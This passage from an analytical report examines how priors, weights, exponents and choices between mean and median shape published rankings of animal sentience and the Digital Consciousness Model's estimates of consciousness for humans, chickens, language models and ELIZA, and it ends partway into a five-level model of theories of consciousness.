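| Black soldier flies | 0.457 | 0.294 | 0.218 | 0.079–0.574 |
| Cockroaches | 0.297 | 0.265 | 0.184 | 0.018–0.570 |
| Spiders | 0.316 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.016–0.521 |
| Sea hares | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.040 | 0.002–0.384 |
| Earthworms | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.002–0.244 |
| Silkworms | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.002–0.239 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.000–0.268 |

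*Compiled from Duffy and sorted by mean result.*

Carp, crayfish, fruit flies and salmon are practically tied. Their means differ by at most 0.002, which is less than the random error of about 0.003 in each mean with 10,000 draws (own estimate), so a rerun could easily change their order.

Updating on the markers mostly preserves the order set by the priors. Pigs end up with about eleven times silkworms' probability of sentience, and on a logarithmic scale the priors account for 84 per cent of that difference (own calculation). Only the black soldier fly moves far, dropping from fifth place to twelfth. Raising the published changes to the fourth power gives rough estimates of the underlying scores, which are about 1.3 times the score of unconscious human processes for fruit flies and under 0.2 times for black soldier flies. This sevenfold gap probably has a lot to do with how many laboratories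 keep fruit flies.

The simulation treats unknown markers as absent in every draw, but it counts a marker judged "likely no" as present in one draw in eight. So if the first experiment on a marker in black soldier flies leaned against its presence, the flies' estimated probability of sentience would, oddly, go up.

### Where the wide ranges come from

The probability ranges attached to the verbal judgements have no effect on the results, although they appear to allow for uncertainty. The program picks a new probability for every marker in every draw and uses it once, so a "likely yes" marker is present in 87.5 per cent of draws, just as it would be if its probability were fixed at 0.875. To represent the possibility that reviewers were too generous in general, the program would have to shift many markers together in the same draw.

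Chance in the markers also adds little variation. Suppose an animal has twenty markers, all judged "lean yes". Its score averages 12.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. After the fourth root, a difference of one standard deviation changes the probability by only about 4 per cent in either direction (own calculation).

Nearly all the width therefore comes from the priors. Duffy built these by weighting equally the 2019 views of three members of the invertebrate team, Marcus Davis, Daniela Waldhorn and Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford). Davis gave a low, a high and a best estimate. Wildeford gave single percentages, which Duffy widened by a tenth in each direction. Waldhorn gave only categories, which Duffy converted into ranges, such as 0.65 to 0.9 for "probably yes" and 0.5 to 0.65 for "possibly yes".

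Their views differ widely for many invertebrates, so the pooled distribution has three humps. For bees, the bottom of the range comes from Davis's 2 to 50 per cent and the top from Waldhorn's "probably yes". The range therefore mostly reflects disagreement between colleagues rather than scientific uncertainty. The median falls close to the middle estimate, which is often Wildeford's. Waldhorn and colleagues record Wildeford's estimates as 30 per cent for fruit flies and 5 per cent for sea hares, and the pooled medians are 0.309 and 0.050.

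The conversion also produced numbers that Waldhorn had declined to give. Waldhorn thought the field too immature for informative estimates and warned that the steps between categories need not be equal. But the conversion put "probably yes" (fruit flies) 0.2 above "possibly yes" (ants), a difference of about 0.07 after averaging over three people. That is nearly three quarters of the gap between the two insects' mean priors (own calculation).

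The simulation also counts much of the marker evidence twice, once in the priors and again in the update. All three assessors wrote their estimates after the team had spent a year compiling a table of 53 features, and Duffy's marker data extend and update that table. Wildeford, for example, recalled moving from 10 to 30 per cent on fruit flies during the project, and the simulation uses the higher figure as its prior.

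Overlapping ranges are also weaker evidence about order than they appear, because they can occur even when every assessor ranks the species the same way. Suppose three assessors give species A probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and species B 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. All three rank A first. But if a program picks an assessor separately for each species, it will often compare different assessors' probabilities, and A comes out ahead in only six of the nine combinations. If it picks the same assessor for both species, A always comes out ahead (own calculation). Davis thought the relative rankings were probably more valuable than the point estimates, and separate draws lose the information about rankings.

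### Five to one, or all to nothing

The fivefold weight for high-confidence markers does not affect the main results. The chosen set contains only high-confidence markers, so every marker in S and U has a weight of five, and the fives cancel when S is divided by U. In effect, the headline model weights the high-confidence markers equally and gives all the others a weight of zero.

When animals show both high-confidence markers and others, the multiplier on the high-confidence ones can decide the order. Suppose animal A shows four high-confidence markers and two others, while animal B shows two high-confidence markers and ten others. A leads by 22 to 20 with a multiplier of five, B leads by 16 to 14 with a multiplier of three, and they tie at four. If the multiplier were equally likely to fall anywhere from one to ten, A would lead in two thirds of draws (own calculations). Duffy's program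 fixes the multiplier at five, so the width of the published intervals doesn't reflect how much people disagree about the weights.

Duffy reports that the results from the five sets overlapped enough that using only one would not mislead. This overlap is weak evidence about the weights, because all five sets use the same wide priors. Even if another set doubled the bees' score relative to unconscious human processes, the bees' probability of sentience would rise by only 19 per cent, and the new range would overlap almost completely with the old one.

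The fourth root makes much of the order less sensitive to reweighting. The table shows how much the ratio of two animals' marker scores would have to change in the lower-ranked animal's favour for the two to tie.

| Leader and runner-up | Ratio of mean results | Change in relative marker score needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and bees | 1.68 | 8.0 times |
| Bees and crabs | 1.09 | 1.4 times |
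| Crabs and ants | 1.42 | 4.1 times |
| Ants and spiders | 1.17 | 1.9 times |
| Spiders and sea hares | 2.01 | 16 times |

*Own approximations from the published means, with the priors unchanged.*

Modest changes to the weights could reorder the animals ranked from bees to crabs, or those ranked from ants to spiders, but only a drastic change would move an animal between these groups. However, the reliability of the gaps between the groups depends on the priors used to estimate them.

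### The exponent is also a weight

Taking logarithms of the formula turns it into a weighted sum:

ln P = ln(prior) + ¼ ln(S) − ¼ ln(U)

The last term is the same for every animal, apart from chance variation, so the order depends only on the logarithm of the prior, with a weight of 1, and the logarithm of the marker score, with a weight of ¼. As shares of the total, these weights are 80 per cent for the prior and 20 per cent for the markers. An exponent of ½ would make them 67 and 33 per cent, and an exponent of 1 would make them equal.

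Duffy calls the choice of ¼ "somewhat arbitrary", says ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified, and invites others to try different values. Readers can do this roughly with the published means.

| Animal | Exponent ⅙ | Exponent ¼ (published) | Exponent ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black soldier flies | 0.34 | 0.294 | 0.19 |
| Ants | 0.31 | 0.300 | 0.27 |
| Cockroaches | 0.28 | 0.265 | 0.24 |
| Spiders | 0.28 | 0.257 | 0.21 |

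*First and last columns are own approximations, which treat each animal's marker score as a fixed number.*

Black soldier flies rank first of the four at one exponent Duffy considers reasonable and last at another. They tie with ants at an exponent of about 0.235, so a different choice of exponent could easily have reversed the published order of those two.

The ranking of bees and fruit flies is less clear. Bees have a higher prior than fruit flies but a lower marker score. On the means, fruit flies overtake bees at an exponent of roughly 0.6, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 0.5 to 0.7. On the medians, where the bees' prior is much further ahead, the flies would need an exponent of about 2.8. If the marker ratio multiplied the odds, as in Bayes' theorem, the break-even exponent on the means would be about 1. All these exponents are this report's own approximations.

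The priors already include much of the marker evidence, which is a decent argument for a small exponent but not for ¼ over ⅙. Rethink Priorities has published the code, so an analyst could rerun the simulation with the exponent drawn at random. A version from July 2023 avoids the choice of exponent by assuming distributions for the probability of sentience instead of using marker lists.

### Borrowed priors

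The 2019 assessments left out five of the eighteen animals, so Duffy gave them the priors of animals considered similar: pigs got the cows' prior, carp and salmon the crabs', silkworms the earthworms', and black soldier flies the fruit flies'. (The published means for the two flies are 0.457 and 0.425, a bigger difference than chance should produce. With 0.425, black soldier flies would average about 0.27 and keep their place.)

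Because the priors dominate the results, these substitutions largely determine where the five animals rank. Carp and salmon are level with crayfish because all three start from nearly the same priors. If the two fish had been given the prior for chickens, which are also vertebrates, carp would average about 0.85 and rank fourth, ahead of octopuses. Silkworms are insects, and with the cockroaches' prior they would average 0.22 instead of 0.08 and pass both earthworms and sea hares (own approximations).

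The fish priors also conflict with Rethink Priorities' stated view that there is no good argument for putting the probability that carp or salmon are sentient below 0.3. In the simulation, the 5th percentile for carp is 0.081 and the median is just above 0.3.

### Mean or median

Cockroaches have a higher mean probability of sentience than spiders (0.265 to 0.257) but a lower median (0.184 to 0.208). Both rankings use the same evidence and weights. Spiders have the higher prior on either measure, but the markers favour cockroaches. This reverses the spiders' small lead in the mean priors (0.316 to 0.297) but only narrows their larger lead in the medians (0.255 to 0.205).

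A single opinion can produce such a split, as it does for sea hares and earthworms. Waldhorn placed sea hares one category above earthworms, while Davis's range went up to 20 per cent for earthworms but only 5 per cent for sea hares. The mean fully reflects Waldhorn's high figure, so sea hares rank well ahead on it, at 0.128 to 0.083. Earthworms have the slightly higher median, at 0.041 to 0.040.

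The mean is the right summary for someone who wants a single probability of sentience, because uncertain probabilities are combined by averaging them. A charity calculating the expected number of sentient animals it could help would use the means, 0.265 and 0.257. The median shows only where the middle of the simulated opinions lies. Extreme views affect it less, but in a distribution with three humps it can change a lot when one assessor changes position slightly.

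The choice between median and mean matters even more for the project's welfare ranges, which build on these probabilities and are measured relative to a human's. In *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023), after adjustment for the probability of sentience, shrimp rank eighth of eleven animals on the median and fourth on the mean. Octopuses rank below chickens on the median but above them on the mean. One of the models behind the estimates, "undiluted experience", has a long upper tail that raises the mean but barely changes the median.

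### Weights on whole models

The welfare ranges average several models, so they also depend on the weight given to each model. Duffy tested the effect of these weights by adding a model based only on neuron counts and giving it a ninth of the weight. The order of the eleven animals stayed the same on both the mean and the median.

The scale of the numbers makes this result almost inevitable, so it offers little reassurance. Relative to humans, the neuron model gives salmon 0.00016 and bees about a millionth, so averaging it in shrinks every estimate by roughly the same proportion. Neuron counts would need about 98 per cent of the weight to put salmon above bees on the mean (own calculation). Someone who thinks neurons matter would hardly consider averaging a fair test. Multiplying the models, or ranking the animals under each one separately, would give a different answer.

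Some readers have told Rethink Priorities that they find it implausible for bees to rank above salmon. The organisation shares their doubt, but notes that the two ranges overlap heavily and says it knows no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. Leaving the result alone was probably better than changing it to fit intuition, because such a change would have hidden another weight inside the scores.

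A later book from the project weights a neurophysiological model at 30 per cent, an equality model at 10 per cent and a simple additive model at 60 per cent. A commenter in the discussion of *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* calls these weights close to arbitrary. The commenter argues that people who have little idea how to weight models rarely give any of them less than a tenth of an even share, so a badly mistaken model can keep a lot of influence. In the same discussion, Fischer says that giving 20 per cent to the hypothesis that animals have welfare ranges of zero wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. Both points concern the size of the estimates. Giving 20 per cent to a model that puts every animal at zero would multiply all the estimates by 0.8 and leave their order unchanged. Moving weight between the neurophysiological and additive models could change the order.

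### Sampling whole viewpoints

Bruns and Davies simulated disagreement between theories more directly in *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty* (2022). They estimated moral weight, which is how much an event affecting an animal should count compared with the same event affecting a human. Moral weight is different from the probability of sentience, so their 0.002 for a chicken doesn't contradict Duffy's 0.876.

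Each of the simulation's 10,000 iterations combines one theory of suffering with one theory of value. Under "unconscious animal" theories (3 per cent of iterations), animals feel nothing. Under "muted consciousness" (62 per cent), they suffer less than humans, in proportion to some measure of the brain. Under "same suffering" (30 per cent), they suffer as much as humans, and under the "Tinker Bell" theory (5 per cent), they may suffer more because they have no other thoughts to dilute the pain. The theories of value give animals' suffering no weight (10 per cent), less weight than humans' (30 per cent) or equal weight (60 per cent).

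| Animal | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Cow | 0.3 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| Pig | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Chicken | 0.3 | 0.00006 | 0.002 |
| Salmon | 0.3 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Cricket | 0.3 | 0.0000002 | 0.000003 |

*Compiled from Bruns and Davies, whose figures have one significant digit.*

To one digit, the arithmetic mean is the same for a cricket as for a cow. In 18 per cent of iterations, the same-suffering theory coincides with equal consideration and gives every animal exactly 1. These values dominate the mean because the brain-based theories give much smaller numbers. The geometric mean needs a substitute for zero, and Bruns and Davies warn that their choice of 10⁻¹⁶ could shift the results by orders of magnitude. The choice shouldn't affect the ranking, however. Zeros occur in about 12.7 per cent of iterations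 for every animal, so using 10⁻¹⁰ instead would multiply all six geometric means by about 6 (own calculations).

Among the theories of suffering, only muted consciousness distinguishes between the animals. Their order therefore depends heavily on how its 62 per cent weight is divided: 20 points for brain size relative to what is expected for the body, 20 for cortical neurons, 15 for all neurons, 5 for the ratio of brain to body and 2 for brain mass. A cow gets about 0.076 for relative brain size, which is its score of 0.58 divided by the human score of about 7.6.

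Bruns and Davies guessed these percentages from their general reading and say that the results are very sensitive to them. Heather Browning, who also worked on the British crab and octopus review, commented that Bruns and Davies do not say how many papers they surveyed or how they inferred the authors' views.

Picking theories at random does not test those guesses. Each iteration puts all the weight on one theory of each kind, but the percentages that set how often each theory is picked never change, so the 10,000 iterations show how far the theories disagree under one fixed set of weights. An analyst would also have to vary the percentages to find out whether cows belong above pigs. Bruns and Davies suggest surveying experts and using one expert's views in each iteration, as in Gaffney and colleagues' design, because people who think animals' suffering doesn't matter probably hold the Tinker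 Bell theory less often than everyone else.

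## The Digital Consciousness Model's order of humans, chickens, chatbots and ELIZA

In Duffy's simulation of eighteen animals, the priors largely decided the order. The Digital Consciousness Model removes that influence by giving every candidate the same prior, one in six. Derek Shiller, Hayley Clatterbuck, Duffy and colleagues designed the model, which Rethink Priorities published in January 2026, to estimate the probability that a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. They ran it on humans, chickens, the language models of 2024 (such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using a few fixed rules. Chandaria and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the model, call it the first systematic Bayesian hierarchical model for assessing AI consciousness.

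### From 206 indicators to a probability

The model uses 206 indicators as evidence, which are specific properties such as being made of carbon or being able to solve abstract visual puzzles. Each indicator bears on one of 20 broader features, such as intelligence, self-modelling or biological similarity to humans, sometimes through an intermediate "subfeature". How the features bear on consciousness depends on the stance, which is a theory or general view of what indicates consciousness.

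Some of the 13 stances are scientific theories, including global workspace theory, higher-order theory and integrated information theory. Others are rules of thumb. On the Person-like stance, a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. On Cognitive Complexity, the evidence for consciousness is rich, interconnected processing. On Biological Analogy, it is resemblance to living organisms, and on Embodied Agency, it is the use of feedback to steer a body towards goals.

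For each candidate, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Experts give a probability that the candidate has each indicator, and the developers average their answers.
2. The program uses these averages to draw every indicator as present or absent.
3. It picks a stance, starts from the prior of 1/6, and updates on the indicators to obtain a posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account.
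4. It repeats this for hundreds of sets of indicators under each stance, then pools the results.

Duffy's earlier simulation counted unknown markers as absent. The Digital Consciousness Model skips any indicator on which the experts withheld judgement, so a lack of research doesn't count directly against an animal.

Sixteen experts answered the survey on language models, but only six completed it, and two answered the survey on chickens. The developers filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves because they considered them uncontroversial.

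### How verbal labels become weights

The developers gave each link between a feature and a stance two labels, rather than a weight that could be varied. They based the labels on the literature and conversations with experts. "Support" indicates how much more common the feature is among conscious systems than among others. "Demandingness" indicates how rare it is among systems that are not conscious.

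Take a feature with strong support that is strongly demanding. "Strongly demanding" means odds of 8 to 1 that a non-conscious system lacks the feature, so one in nine has it. The program writes this as the pair (3, 24), since 3/27 is one ninth. "Strong support" has a value of 8, which the program triples because the feature is strongly demanding. Multiplying the first number of the pair by 24 gives (72, 24), so three quarters of conscious systems should have the feature. Finding it therefore multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.75/0.11, or about 6.7, and finding it absent multiplies them by 0.25/0.89, or about 0.3. (The program treats these proportions as uncertain and draws them from distributions around the stated values.)

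| Support | Demandingness | Likelihood ratio if present | If absent | Posterior if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelming | 45 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Weak | Overwhelming | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Weak | Weak | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

*Likelihood ratios from the model's documentation; posteriors are own calculations for a single feature and a prior of 1/6.*

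The second row is odd because an overwhelmingly demanding feature with "weak" support counts for more, when present, than a strongly demanding feature with "strong" support. The developers define support as the likelihood ratio of a feature that is present, and weak support as a ratio of 1.5. But the program multiplies support by eight for overwhelmingly demanding features, which gives this one a ratio of 9.8. The developers' reason is that highly diagnostic features should carry more weight. That is a sensible aim, but the multipliers (8, 3 and 1.5) are weights like any others, and someone choosing the word "weak" might not expect them.

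A single label can also determine the result under a stance. The Biological Analogy stance gives biological similarity overwhelming support and overwhelming demandingness. Lacking that feature is enough to lower a system's probability of consciousness from the prior of 1/6 to 0.02, the median posterior for language models on that stance.

### The published order

| Candidate | Median, stances weighted equally | Median, expert weights | Lowest stance median | Highest stance median |
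|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 (Recurrent Processing, pure) | 0.96 (Biological Analogy) |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 (Higher-Order Thought) | 0.82 (Embodied Agency) |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 (Biological Analogy, Field Mechanisms) | 0.57 (Cognitive Complexity) |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | – | 0.03 (Recurrent Processing, pure) |

*Field Mechanisms looks for electromagnetic fields that influence how a system processes information.*

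The developers do not endorse these probabilities, which depend heavily on the prior. Humans get only 0.85 because the calculation uses nothing except the prior and the indicators, and so ignores the fact that people know from their own experience that they are conscious. What the developers do tentatively endorse is the order, along with the direction and strength of the evidence. They express the strength as likelihood ratios: 28.33 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for language models and 0.05 for ELIZA. (ELIZA's ratio seems to come from a posterior rounded to 0.01. A posterior of 0.006 gives 0.03.)

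Humans rank first under any weighting of the stances. Their median is higher than that of chickens and language models on every stance, and their lowest median is twenty times ELIZA's highest. Chickens likewise always rank above ELIZA, because their median never falls below 0.20 and ELIZA's never rises above 0.03.

Language models might not dominate ELIZA, because neither has a body or biology. On Biological Analogy, for instance, the two could tie, or ELIZA could lead by about 0.01. But language models lead by at least 0.54 on Cognitive Complexity, so ELIZA could rank above them only if someone gave that stance less than about 2 per cent of the weight (own calculation).

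### Chickens and language models

Whether chickens rank above language models depends on the weights given to the stances. Chickens score higher on eleven stances, and language models score higher on Cognitive Complexity and Person-like. Chickens get some of their lowest scores on those two stances, and language models get some of theirs on Biological Analogy and Embodied Agency, the stances that favour chickens most. Chandaria and colleagues regard this split between cognitive and biological stances as exactly what their theory of levels predicts.

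Limits on each gap are enough to test the order. No stance puts language models above 0.57 or chickens below 0.20, so language models can lead chickens by at most 0.37 on either of the two stances where they rank higher. On nine of the other stances, language models are below the prior of 1/6. Chickens have about 0.57 on global workspace theory and 0.82 on Embodied Agency, and they must have at least 0.57 on Biological Analogy because it is one of their three best stances.

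| Stance | Chickens' median minus language models' |
|---|---|
| Embodied Agency | At least 0.65 |
| Biological Analogy | At least 0.55 |
| Global Workspace Theory | At least 0.40 |
| Field Mechanisms | At least 0.18 |
| Higher-Order Thought, Attention Schema, Integrated Information, Computational Analogy, Recurrent Processing (perceptual) | At least 0.03 each |
| Simple Valence, Recurrent Processing (pure) | Above 0 |
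| Cognitive Complexity, Person-like | No lower than −0.37 each |

*Own calculations from the published medians. Computational Analogy looks for overall similarity to human information processing, and Simple Valence for signs that a system evaluates things as good or bad.*

Suppose Cognitive Complexity and Person-like have a combined weight of w, and the other eleven stances share the rest equally. Chickens lead by an average of at least 0.178 on those eleven, so the earliest possible tie comes when

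0.37w = 0.178(1 − w)

or w = 0.32. With equal weights, the two stances have 2/13 of the total, or 15 per cent, so their share would have to at least double before language models could pass chickens. The true break-even weight is probably well above 32 per cent, because this calculation takes the least favourable value for chickens on every stance. If language models led by 0.30 on their two stances and trailed by an average of 0.35 on the rest, it would be 54 per cent (own calculations).

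If all weightings are equally likely, chickens lead in at least 89 per cent of them, again assuming the worst case on every stance (own calculation). As with long tables of markers, though, random draws rarely represent people with strong views. Only about 5 per cent of draws give the two stances more than a third of the weight.

The break-even weight also depends on where the rest of the weight goes. For example, someone might give weight only to Cognitive Complexity and higher-order theory. Under higher-order theory, chickens score 0.20 and language models score between 0.02 and 0.17. If chickens score 0.25 on Cognitive Complexity, chickens and language models tie when Cognitive Complexity has between 9 and 36 per cent of the weight (own calculation). An even split would put language models ahead. Some serious views of consciousness could therefore reverse the order, although this takes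 a fairly specific combination of stances and weights.

### What the experts' ratings add

The developers set the expert weights by asking thirteen consciousness researchers to rate each stance's plausibility from 0 to 10, then making the weights proportional to the average ratings. The medians hardly changed. This is weak evidence that weights don't matter, because averaging ratings from thirteen people who disagree tends to produce nearly equal weights. For example, Biological Analogy received ratings from 0 to 9 and got 10 per cent of the weight, close to the 8 per cent it has in an equal split. Every stance got between 3 and 11 per cent (own calculations).

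The individual ratings are a better test. When each person's ratings are converted into a separate set of weights, the combined share of Cognitive Complexity and Person-like ranges from 5 to 35 per cent.

| Weighting | Combined share of the two stances | Chickens' minimum lead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 0.09 |
| Average of all respondents | 16% | 0.11 |
| Respondent d, highest share | 35% | 0.08 |
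| Respondent m | 21% | 0.04 |
| Respondent c, smallest minimum lead | 25% | 0.03 |

*Own calculations, using weighted averages of the stance medians and ignoring stances a respondent did not rate.*

Chickens stay ahead under all thirteen sets of weights. Respondent d gives the two stances more than 32 per cent of the weight, but also gives 25 per cent to global workspace theory and 17.5 per cent to Biological Analogy, where chickens have large leads. Respondent c gives the two stances less weight than d does, yet the result is closer to a tie, mainly because c gives Biological Analogy no weight.

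The rule for converting plausibility ratings into probabilities is another choice. Someone who rates one theory 9 and another 3 may consider the first far more than three times as likely. Squaring the ratings before converting them would give more weight to each person's preferred stances, and would cut respondent c's minimum lead for chickens almost to zero (own calculation). The average weights are less sensitive to this choice than the individual ones.

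The model includes recurrent processing theory as two stances, one about feedback within perception and a "pure" version about feedback of any kind. Experts rated both below the average stance, at 3.9 and 3.2, but together they receive 13 per cent of the expert weight, more than the 11 per cent for Computational Analogy, which has the highest average rating (5.9). The same splitting effect inflates categories with many markers. Splitting the theory makes little difference to the order here, because merging the two versions into one stance of normal weight would raise the combined equal-weight share of Cognitive Complexity and Person-like only from 15 to 17 per cent (own calculations).

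Grouping all the stances is a more demanding check. Suppose an analyst gives a third of the weight to each of three families: Cognitive Complexity and Person-like; Biological Analogy, Embodied Agency and Field Mechanisms; and the other eight stances. Cognitive Complexity and Person-like, the two stances that favour language models, then have 33 per cent of the weight between them, but chickens still lead by at least 0.05 because the biological stances gain weight too. Biological Analogy and Embodied Agency, where chickens have their largest leads, each rise from 8 to 11 per cent (own calculation).

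The weights could also take account of each stance's score for humans. People know that humans are conscious, so a stance that gives humans only 0.60 is less accurate on this point than one that gives them 0.96. Multiplying each stance's weight by its human median would raise the combined share of Cognitive Complexity and Person-like to 23 per cent at most, still below 32 (own calculation). The developers warn that a low human score may be due to a lack of good indicators, not a fault in the theory. They also suggest that people who are confident that birds are conscious could give less weight to stances that deny it. That is reasonable for assessing an AI system, but it can't help to decide whether chickens rank above one, because the weights would already reflect a judgement about chickens.

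### A median that can hide change

The published 0.08 for language models is the median of all the pooled runs, in which most stances produce low values. An average over the 13 stances would be higher. Cognitive Complexity gives language models 0.57, three other stances give them more than 1/6, and the remaining nine give them at least 0.02. With the lowest values these limits allow, the average would be (0.57 + 0.50 + 0.18)/13, or about 0.10, and with the highest it would be about 0.27 (own calculations).

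As in the eighteen-animal simulation, the mean is the appropriate summary for someone who wants a single probability, here someone who is unsure which stance is right. The difference affects one of the developers' main conclusions, that the evidence is against consciousness in 2024 language models because 0.08 is below the prior of 1/6. Within these limits, the mean could be on either side of 1/6, so they do not determine whether someone who weighted the stances equally should become more or less confident that the models are conscious.

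The pooled median also responds poorly to new evidence. If language models rose to 1 on both the Cognitive Complexity and Person-like stances, the median would barely change, since nearly all runs under those stances are probably above 0.08 already. The mean would rise by at least 0.06 (own calculation). The mean is therefore better for tracking AI systems over time, and reporting the result for each stance is better still.

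### When a common prior can change the order

The developers tested five priors. Three had averages of 10, 17 and 90 per cent, and two had an average of 50 per cent, one held loosely and the other firmly. They found the same order of systems under all five.

For a single stance with a fixed likelihood ratio for each candidate, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by that ratio. If two candidates start with the same prior, the one with the higher ratio therefore ranks higher, whatever the prior is. Repeating the calculation with other common priors cannot reveal a problem with the order.

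An average over several stances has no such guarantee. The following example uses two equally weighted stances.

| Candidate | Likelihood ratio, stance 1 | Likelihood ratio, stance 2 | Average posterior, prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

*Constructed example; own calculations.*

At all three priors, X is almost certainly conscious under one stance and almost certainly not under the other, so its average probability stays near one half. The evidence about Y is neutral, so Y's posterior equals the prior. X therefore ranks above Y at low priors and below it at high ones, even though both always start from the same prior and the evidence and stance weights stay fixed.

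Language models look somewhat like X, with high scores on a few stances and very low ones on others, but under equal weights they still rank below chickens. Their highest median, 0.57, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, and the chickens' lowest, 0.20, to a ratio of 1.25. On global workspace theory, chickens also have a ratio of about 6.6, while language models have one below 1. At any common prior, then, chickens lead by at least as much on global workspace theory as language models do on Cognitive Complexity. Chickens' lead on Biological Analogy is likewise at least as large as any deficit on Person-like, and they score higher on all the other stances (own calculation).

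The same argument works for the average expert weights, which are slightly higher for global workspace theory than for Cognitive Complexity, and considerably higher for Biological Analogy than for Person-like. The model may also overstate the evidence, because its program treats indicators of the same subfeature as independent and so risks counting related abilities twice. Raising every likelihood ratio to the same power below 1 would crudely correct for this, and by the same argument chickens would still lead.

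With more lopsided weights, whether chickens or language models rank higher can depend on the prior. Suppose Cognitive Complexity gets 75 per cent of the weight and Biological Analogy 25 per cent, and chickens have medians of 0.25 and 0.75 on these stances at a prior of 1/6. Language models then lead by 0.43 to 0.38 at that prior, but chickens lead by 0.70 to 0.67 at a prior of 1/2 (own calculation, with assumed values for chickens). The higher prior raises chickens' scores on both stances, while language models stay low on Biological Analogy and are already too high on Cognitive Complexity to rise much.

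These calculations treat the likelihood ratios as fixed, which is only approximately true in the model. Because the model treats the strength of each link as uncertain, the same evidence can have a different effect under different priors. On the pure version of recurrent processing, for example, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness in language models when the 50 per cent prior was loose but lowered it when the prior was firm.

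Giving candidates different priors can change their order. The developers tried 10 per cent for the two AI systems and 90 per cent for humans and chickens, which widens the gap between the two groups. For language models to draw level with chickens, their prior odds would have to be about eleven times as high, since 4.6/0.43 is 10.7. If chickens start at 1/6, language models would have to start at about 0.68 (own approximation), and few people would begin there before looking at any evidence. A common prior also prevents anyone from ranking a candidate higher simply by assuming it is more likely to be conscious.

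### Coarser labels and a handful of surveys

The developers also merged the nine labels for support and demandingness into five, so that "overwhelming" became "strong" and "moderate" became "weak", and reran the model for eleven of the thirteen stances. The order stayed broadly the same, but many results moved much closer to the prior, which suggests that the model's order is more reliable than its estimates of how strong the evidence is. Under global workspace theory, the probability of consciousness fell from about 0.80 to 0.40 for humans and from about 0.57 to 0.30 for chickens. The corresponding likelihood ratios fell from about 20 to 3.3 for humans and from about 6.6 to 2.1 for chickens (own calculation).

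This test still does not vary the content of the stances. For instance, the developers decided that biological similarity counts under Biological Analogy and also, with moderate support, under Computational Analogy and the perceptual version of recurrent processing. Someone who thinks that similarity of processing has nothing to do with biology would remove the link to Computational Analogy. Changing the stance weights cannot represent this objection, because it concerns the content of a stance.

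The chicken row depends on two experts' answers, and the developers averaged the answers before running the model. Running it separately for each expert, which they list as future work, would show whether anyone's answers reverse the order. This check matters particularly for language models, because some indicators are hard to judge without already having a view about AI minds. One is whether a system shows consistent preferences across contexts. Two experts who see the same behaviour may answer differently if one thinks chatbots merely imitate preferences and the other takes their choices at face value.

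The order is also easier to preserve with four candidates than in a longer list. Only one of the six pairs, chickens and language models, is open to serious dispute. Rethink Priorities plans to add insects, roundworms, reasoning models and systems such as Waymo's self-driving software. Many of these will probably score close to one another, so a stable order from humans to ELIZA is little evidence that the Digital Consciousness Model can rank a bee against a self-driving car.

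### Newer language models

Far more capable systems have replaced the language models of 2024 and would presumably score higher on Cognitive Complexity, but with equal weights, that alone would not put them above chickens. Even if a new model scored 1 on both Cognitive Complexity and Person-like, it would lead chickens by at most 1.60 on those two stances combined, while chickens would still lead by at least 1.95 on the other stances combined if those scores stayed the same (own calculation).

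Gains on the stances that concern internal architecture could change this. Global workspace theory contributes at least 0.40 to the chickens' total, and findings such as Anthropic's 2026 work on workspace-like representations could lead experts to revise their answers. If the hypothetical model also matched chickens on that stance, the chickens' guaranteed lead on the other stances would fall to 1.55, which would no longer be enough to rule out a change of order.

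## A five-level model in which theory weights move the estimate for chatbots

The Digital Consciousness Model lists its 13 stances side by side, even though several overlap. Chandaria and colleagues instead sort theories of consciousness by how detailed a description of a system each one requires, and assign a weight to each level of detail. Depending on the weights, their model, published in September 2026, puts the probability that current chatbots are conscious anywhere from 0.001 to 0.793. The fourteen authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness may require being alive, so they disagree about how to set the weights.

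### Five levels of description

An engineer can describe a sorting program by its input and output, by its algorithm, or by the activity of the chip that runs it. The more detailed description always determines the coarser one. Two copies of an algorithm produce the same output, but many different algorithms could produce it too. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these three levels, and Chandaria and colleagues split the most detailed one into three, making five in all.

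| Level | What the description covers | Theories assigned to it | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism | 9 |
| 2. Computational | Algorithms | Global workspace, higher-order, recurrent processing, attention schema and predictive processing theories | 7 |
| 3. Intrinsic causal-structural | How physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory; physical versions of three level 2 theories | 7 |
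| 4. Organismic | How a living body maintains and regulates itself | Biological naturalism, Seth's "beast machine" theory | 6 |
| 5. Organism-environment | How a body and its surroundings interact | Enactivism, sensorimotor contingency theory | 8 |

*Compiled from Chandaria and colleagues; selected theories.*

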